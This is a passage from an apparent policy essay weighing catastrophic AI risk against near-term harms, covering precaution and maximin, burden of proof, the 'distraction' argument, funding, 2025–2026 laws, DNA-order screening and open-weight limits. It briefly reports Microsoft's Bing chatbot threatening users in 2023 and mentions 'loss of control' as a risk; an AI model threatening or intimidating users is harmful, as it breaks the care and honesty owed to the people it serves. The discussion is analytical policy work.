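Calculating expected value requires a probability, and some people think nobody has a usable one for an AI catastrophe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes a rule that could apply in such cases. He argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He thinks people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay when the costs of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later. A careful calculation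 could correct both mistakes. His third reason is that some dangers have no known probability, so a government facing one cannot do the calculation.

A well-known rule for such dangers, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) applies it to AI and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent. The survey by Grace and colleagues showed that such a majority can depend on how the question is worded.

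Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that someone will build a superhuman AI, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will then destroy us. Each step has partial precedents, such as the species that humans have driven to extinction. With invented chances of 50, 20 and 10 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. If each chance could be half or twice as large, the risk could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8 per cent. Such an estimate is rough, but anyone who trusts it no longer needs maximin, a rule for making decisions without probabilities.

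Sunstein returned to the problem in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, where he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying how likely AI is to cause horrific harm in the next 50 years. Even so, he does not think maximin always applies. He draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who holds that it suits cases in which probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

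People care a great deal about what they would lose if advanced AI were banned. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate even one, it might have no money left to prevent an extremely bad harm with a 90 per cent chance of happening. People who put near-term harms first have a similar fear. But this objection is weak when a precaution is cheap, and Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

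He thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare. Regulators can often set upper and lower limits on a probability, and sometimes those limits are enough to decide. In the example above, a government sure that the yearly chance of a pandemic lay between 0.06 and 5 per cent could choose the pandemic programme without knowing more. If the range ran from 0.001 to 5 per cent, it would still have to make a judgement.

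The main objection to precaution is that restrictions carry risks of their own. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the strongest versions of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Restricting AI could delay a medicine or deprive defenders of a tool. For example, Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse the attack on its own systems because the models' safeguards prevented it. Winter and Bullock say that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear power too expensive.

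They also answer the claim that extinction is an infinite loss and so outweighs any finite benefit. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be infinite too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the loss alone settles the question. Their own rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, also has a weakness. The record comes from people who survived those technologies, so it could not include one that killed everyone.

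### Who has to prove what

Opponents of early restrictions want someone to demonstrate AI's marginal risk first. The investor Martin Casado argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understood what risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor object on principle. According to Tokson, they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. It is much more persuasive against a ban on doing something useful than against a requirement that a company report its test results.

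The other side argues that proof of a catastrophe would come too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights 39 per cent of the time. For a rarer disaster, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety.

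The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Several AI companies faced this choice in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that new models would help beginners make biological weapons. They added safeguards before release, though someone who demanded proof of danger would not have required this.

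Casper and colleagues wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* partly in reply to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers including Bommasani and Narayanan. The 17 researchers wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues object that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more evidence to delay regulation.

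They therefore distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, such as a duty to register a model or report an incident. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting duties quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted all 15 by February 2025.

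By July 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and many of the others were also calling for policies that would produce evidence, such as testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. They acknowledged that industries had used inconclusive studies to avoid regulation. Both groups could support most of the same reporting duties, even if they still disagreed about banning open-weight models.

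Reporting cannot remove the dilemma, though, because an incident report comes too late if the first incident is a pandemic, and tests of a model do not show how many people will try to misuse it. A government may therefore have to decide about a ban on weak evidence. It can at least vary the standard of proof with the harm a mistake would do, as courts do when they freeze a suspect's assets on less evidence than they need to convict him. A temporary delay to one model's release would then require less evidence than a permanent ban on publishing models.

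### People already wronged

Some people think of the harms of AI as debts, which must be repaid even if a charity would do more good with the money. On this view, the Dutch state owed a remedy to the parents it had wrongly accused of fraud, even if the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. The duty comes from what the state did to them, so a larger benefit to other people does not cancel it.

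The totals may also undercount harm to people with little power. Casper and colleagues point out that AI researchers are much wealthier and more privileged than most of humanity, and that their work on fairness reflects Western experience. These researchers may therefore neglect harms connected with caste, religion or language in India, which has 22 official languages. Expected-value calculations can easily leave out a harm that nobody has studied, which in effect counts it as zero. But they can leave out an unprecedented catastrophe for the same reason, so this is an argument for better evidence about both.

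The duty to right a wrong is clearest when it requires compensation or an end to a harmful practice. It is less clear that preventing next year's discrimination should come before preventing next year's pandemic, because neither harm has happened yet. If a company carelessly released a model that led to the pandemic, the victims would be wronged too. And if righting wrongs took absolute priority, one unpaid claim would matter more than any number of deaths, which hardly anyone believes.

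A more moderate view gives existing wrongs extra weight but doesn't let them outweigh everything. In the earlier example, a government might count each life saved by the hospital programme twice because it bought the faulty systems itself. The programme's 500 lives would then count as 1,000, the same as the pandemic programme's.

Another possibility is to guarantee a minimum. Sunstein cites experiments on distributing goods in which most people preferred the highest average so long as nobody fell below a decent level. For AI, this might mean that anyone wronged by a system is entitled to a hearing and a remedy, and that the government spends the rest of its money wherever it prevents the most harm.

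### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversibility is a reason to favour preventing catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the dead, whereas a state can return money it wrongly took. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some losses now to keep open the option of preventing it later. For example, a developer that delays publishing a model's weights for six months can still publish them afterwards, but it cannot take them back after publishing them. The loss in this case is whatever people miss out on during the delay.

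Delaying a model can also do irreversible harm, for example if someone dies waiting for a medicine it would have helped to develop. Winter and Bullock point out that laws are hard to undo too. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to hire experts, obtain information from developers and create flexible legal powers, so that they can act quickly if the danger becomes clear. They call this "radical optionality" and would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They think even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over.

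This does not follow without an estimate of how much the measure would help. Suppose it had a 5 per cent chance of working, and that success would cut the risk of the pandemic in the example by a hundredth. It would then save an expected five lives a year, a real but limited benefit. Winter and Bullock are concerned with much larger stakes than that pandemic, but they would still have to compare one measure with another.

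Near-term harms can also be irreversible. Some of the Dutch families lost their homes, and a chatbot that makes a suicidal person worse may contribute to a death. A cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion of property could meet the state laws' threshold for catastrophe, even though people could rebuild most of the property. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to protect lives and to be careful about publishing dangerous models, whichever side raises the concern.

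### Whether each side meets its own standard

People who dismiss catastrophic risk for lack of evidence do not always have good evidence for their own claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that fraud and non-consensual sexual images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. Anyone who says that present harms are larger than the catastrophic risk is therefore estimating too. There is even less support for the claim that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for it and offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people more afraid.

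A demand for proof can also block action on near-term harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. As the Workday case shows, evidence of discrimination can be hard to get while companies hold the records. People who want employers to test hiring software before using it already reject the idea that victims must first prove harm. They can object to the cost of similar rules for models that might help someone make a virus, but not to the principle of testing before harm occurs.

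In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. The weight this warning deserves depends on how likely AI is to be normal technology, but they decline to give a probability.

People who put catastrophe first are inconsistent if they multiply a small chance of disaster by an enormous loss but ignore the chance that a restriction will cause a disaster. Precaution is also an awkward principle for the head of an AI company, because the surest way to avoid a model's worst outcome is not to build the model. Company heads usually reply that a less careful competitor would build it anyway. They may be right, but they are then weighing one risk against another and guessing what competitors would do, so they cannot also claim that a possible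 catastrophe justifies precautions however unlikely it is.

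## Whether action on one kind of risk comes at the cost of the other

The imaginary government that had to choose between preventing a pandemic and repairing hospital software could afford only one programme. Real governments usually do some of both, so it matters how much of one they give up by doing the other. Many critics think that near-term harms lose out when people talk about catastrophe. Philosophers call this the distraction argument, and it has three premises:

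1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take a share of them.
3. Near-term harms lose that share.

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) collects nine statements from 2023 claiming that such a distraction occurs. They include a *Nature* editorial and a remark by Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislative attention. Only the *Noema* essay by Richards and colleagues explained how the distraction would happen. They wrote that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same few things.

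The first two premises are hard to deny. A newspaper has one front page, and after the open letters of 2023 the risk of extinction sometimes appeared there. But the third premise does not follow, because that space might otherwise have gone to articles about phones or interest rates. If a newspaper runs ten articles a month on AI, all about near-term harms, and after a famous scientist's warning runs 16, of which five are about catastrophe and 11 about near-term harms, the near-term share of its AI coverage falls from 100 to 69 per cent, while the number of articles on near-term harms rises by one. A critic who quotes the share and a defender who quotes the number would both be right, but neither figure shows how many articles on near-term harms the newspaper would have run without the warning.

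Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they concede that talk of catastrophe could cause some distraction. In their example, someone worried about present systems might want to remove biased and toxic text from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this ineffective. A developer with only one team to assign would have to choose between these priorities.

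### What the public worries about

The best test of the third premise concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in its tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would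 be. These are the changes among people who read the headlines about existential risk:

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

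*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, every group still thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. The third experiment was also larger, and its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But it had no British participants, so it could not show whether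 the fall in the second experiment had occurred mainly among them.

These results count against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction leaves less room in people's minds for fear of bias. But people can rate every danger ten out of ten, so the ratings don't measure competition for limited space, such as a newspaper's front page. The comparison with the control group also tests the effect of reading about catastrophe instead of reading nothing. If an editor replaces an article on hiring software with one on extinction, the relevant comparison is with the group that read about immediate risks.

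A survey taken just after people have read a few headlines cannot show how years of coverage affect legislators, editors or foundation staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Hoes is also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

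Grunewald looked for an effect outside the laboratory, in Google searches since January 2022. Grunewald estimated how interest in 14 topics, critics and organisations changed when interest in extinction risk rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright and AI ethics fell slightly, while interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose. Critics of AI also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of warnings in 2023 as before it. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about catastrophe, calls each piece of this evidence weak. Many other things could have affected the searches.

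Worrying about a risk is also different from acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

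Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than those about inequality or mental health, so near-term messages did not always beat catastrophic ones. People seem to respond to a danger they can picture, whether or not it is happening now. However, the survey tested only three messages per theme, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. It also measured what people found compelling, not what they did afterwards, and in focus groups people who worried about their jobs seldom connected this with politics.

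Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy groups and take the risk of extinction seriously. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children in order to build demand for rules on AI as a whole. If this worked, concern about near-term harms would help efforts to prevent extinction rather than distract from them. But a legislature responding to parents' fears will probably write a law about chatbots for children, which would do nothing to stop someone making a pathogen.

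They also note that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens. AI ranks low among the problems people name, so government offices and foundations could still be distracted even if the public hardly is.

### Money and research

A good test would compare total spending on each kind of risk, year by year, but no such totals exist. Funders do not sort their grants this way, much research addresses both kinds of risk, and AI companies do not publish comparable budgets for their safety work.

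The most useful figures for near-term harms are Grunewald's, which cover grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute DAIR, and AI for the People. The grants listed rose 7 per cent, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023. Ford made two of the 2023 grants in August, months after the open letters. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but three organisations are a small sample, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how long. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say in how AI affects their lives.

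On the other side, the British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals in February 2025. These sums don't settle the question because they are hard to compare. Some cover one year and others five, some pay for laboratory research and others for campaigning, and some were promised but may not have been paid. Both fields seem to have more money than they had in 2021.

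Whether one field has taken money from the other depends on what each funder would otherwise have done, which even perfect funding totals would not show. Open Philanthropy also funds work on global health, pandemics and farm animal welfare, so if it had not funded AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to malaria than to research on biased hiring software. But when a government department has a fixed budget for AI, money it spends on one project is unavailable for others.

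Britain offers the clearest example of an institution narrowing its work. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who wanted a public body to test for bias. It is less clear whether fear of catastrophe was the reason. An American administration hostile to work on bias had just taken office, and the British government was presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

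Researchers' time is scarce too. A virologist who tests chatbots would probably not otherwise be studying loan decisions, so that work takes little time away from near-term harms. The trade-off is greater for researchers who examine the internal workings of models, since they could look for the causes of either bias or deception.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

At first, the EU's recent record seems to show concern about catastrophic risk distracting from near-term harms. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned. Those rules require developers of the most powerful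 models to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control.

However, concerns about cost and competition explain the delay well enough, and the people who asked for it did not cite catastrophic risk. More than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause in July 2025, complaining of cost and complexity. Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, asked for a pause in the high-risk rules that September. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to reduce their administrative costs.

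An indirect effect is still possible, though nobody has shown one. Officials who saw the rules on powerful models as the ones that mattered for safety may have found it easier to put off the others. But the same amending law added the ban on AI tools for undressing people, which is hard to explain if lawmakers had lost interest in near-term harms. The rules that went ahead also cover more than catastrophe, since they require developers to publish a summary of their training data, much as DAIR had demanded in 2023.

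Most AI lawmaking in the United States concerns near-term harms. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and a federal law requires platforms to remove them on request. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed the frontier-safety laws described earlier. Illinois also has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has rules on automated employment decisions. Counting laws is a crude measure, because one broad law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, but the counts give no sign that attention to catastrophe has kept lawmakers from acting on other subjects.

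Fear of burdening business has stopped bills on both kinds of risk. Colorado passed the most ambitious state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but by March 2026 the state had postponed its main provisions until at least June. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, saying it would reduce jobs and investment in the state. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 while signing several on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and vetoed a bill to limit automated management of workers, saying it would place unfocused requirements on businesses. Either year of Newsom's decisions alone might suggest that action on one kind of risk had displaced action on the other, but the kind that lost out changed between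 the two years.

Both kinds of law also have some of the same opponents in Washington. In 2025 members of Congress tried to block states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The proposal would have covered both hiring rules and frontier-safety rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump issued an order to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination.

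International meetings give the distraction argument more support. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those processes work, but Grunewald still counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out. Grunewald gives more weight to President Biden's executive order of the same autumn, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

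A law can also fail after it passes. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell because the law lets each employer decide whether its software counts. Less talk of extinction would not have fixed the weak rule or the limited enforcement.

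### Measures that serve both aims

Whether the two aims conflict depends a good deal on what governments do about them. Here are six common proposals and what each would do:

| Measure | Effect on near-term harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Brings repeated errors and frauds to light | Brings near misses to light |
| Outside audits | Check for bias and false claims | Check for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
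| Researcher access | Lets outsiders measure how often systems fail | Lets outsiders test a developer's claims about safety |
| Bias testing | Reduces discrimination | Little or none |
| DNA-order screening | Little or none | Makes biological weapons harder to obtain |
| Limits on open-weight models | Mixed | Keep some dangerous models out of circulation |

Incident reporting, outside audits and researcher access help with both kinds of risk because they give people outside a company information it would otherwise keep to itself. Using one system for both can also cost less than running two. If an office that collects incident reports cost $10 million a year to run, plus $2 million for specialists in each kind of harm, two separate offices would cost $24 million a year and a joint one $14 million.

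This only works if the law defines its terms broadly enough. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. The incidents it lists concern stolen models, loss of control and catastrophic harm, so a company whose chatbot gave unfair advice to thousands of job applicants would not have to report it. Legislators could add near-term harms to such a list without creating a new reporting system. An audit law also needs broad terms, because an auditor looking for bias needs records of decisions sorted by group, while one looking for dangerous abilities needs to test the model with its safeguards switched off.

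A shared institution can also create the competition that the distraction argument predicts. If one office handles both kinds of harm, an urgent report about a cyberattack may delay complaints about refused loans for months. Reserving staff for each would reduce this risk but give up some of the savings.

Bias testing and DNA-order screening each address only one kind of risk, but they compete little, and mainly for legislators' time. Employers and software vendors pay for bias testing, DNA companies pay for screening, and the inspectors need different training.

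### How DNA-order screening works

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. When orders are screened, software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, such as parts of dangerous pathogens, and the company verifies that the customer is a real organisation or person with a legitimate use before shipping anything. Trained staff can investigate anything the software flags, and may ask the customer for an explanation or refuse the order. The company also keeps a record so that investigators can later trace a threat that got past the first check. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so the makers of those machines need to screen too.

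The software sometimes flags harmless orders. Suppose a company receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and its software wrongly flags one in 200. Staff would then have to examine 500 orders, which at $200 each would add $1 to the cost of the average order. The software itself need not be expensive, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free and open-source tools alongside the commercial ones.

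Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, and formed a consortium to do so in 2009. But under a voluntary system, a customer refused by one company can try another that does not check. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software, and its makers then improved it. The list of sequences will need regular revision as design tools get better, and someone has to decide what belongs on it.

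On 3 June 2026, scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter with its signatures. NSCEB (2026), a US government commission on biotechnology and national security, counted 69 signatories that week, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and executives of companies that make DNA.

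The list also includes people who disagree about nearly everything else in this dispute. Amodei signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, and Drew Endy, who thinks its net effect on biological risk has been fairly limited so far. They could all sign because the argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and say that governments and scientists have recognised the case for screening for decades. Someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build has an extra reason to want screening.

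The letter can also be read as self-interested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, writes that the AI companies helped create the threat they were warning about, yet the duty they proposed would fall on other companies. The DNA makers who signed have a commercial motive too, because they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not. But a law that makes those competitors pay for screening would also close the gap in screening, so in this case the motive is a poor reason to oppose the measure.

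A bill was already pending in Congress when the letter appeared. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced it in February, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Google alertam EUA sobre risco de armas biológicas* (2026). An earlier federal framework for screening had been under review since a 2025 executive order, and officials had not finished a replacement. California legislators were also considering a bill. One of the letter's signatories argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid, and that a federal rule without audits or penalties would be no better than a voluntary guideline. New York City's experience with bias audits supports the second point. The slow progress on screening is also some evidence against the distraction argument, because if fear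 of catastrophe dominated lawmaking, one would expect its least controversial remedy to have become law early.

### Limits on open-weight models

The two aims conflict most clearly over whether to release model weights. People who fear an AI-assisted pandemic want developers to keep dangerous models unpublished. People who worry about bias and concentrated power often want the weights public, so that outside researchers can test a model without the developer's permission and a hospital or small company can run its own copy. Curl and Rozenshtein make the more general point that measures that spread control of AI more widely may make enforcement harder, and that restricting offensive abilities may also weaken useful ones.

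The two camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. Open-weight image models also let people make sexual deepfakes on their own computers, where no company can refuse the request or close the account. A campaigner against deepfakes may therefore want limits on release for much the same reason as a biosecurity specialist. Someone who fears catastrophe may also want open models for defence. Hugging Face, for example, needed one to analyse the attack on its systems.

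A developer could instead keep the weights private and give approved researchers deep access to the model. This would preserve much of the outside scrutiny, though the company would choose its own examiners unless the law gave that job to someone else. A hospital that wants its own copy still couldn't get one. Keeping a model behind a company's service also reduces privacy, because the company can only catch someone planning an attack by monitoring what its users write, most of which is unrelated to attacks.

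How much action on one kind of risk sets back work on the other depends on which open-weight models a government restricts. A rule covering all of them would take away tools that bias researchers use every day and prevent very few attacks, since most of these models are too weak to help attackers much. A rule covering only models shown in testing to give substantial help with biological weapons would barely affect that research. But the narrower rule requires tests that regulators can trust, and the models it covered would be among the most capable, which defenders and smaller competitors most want.
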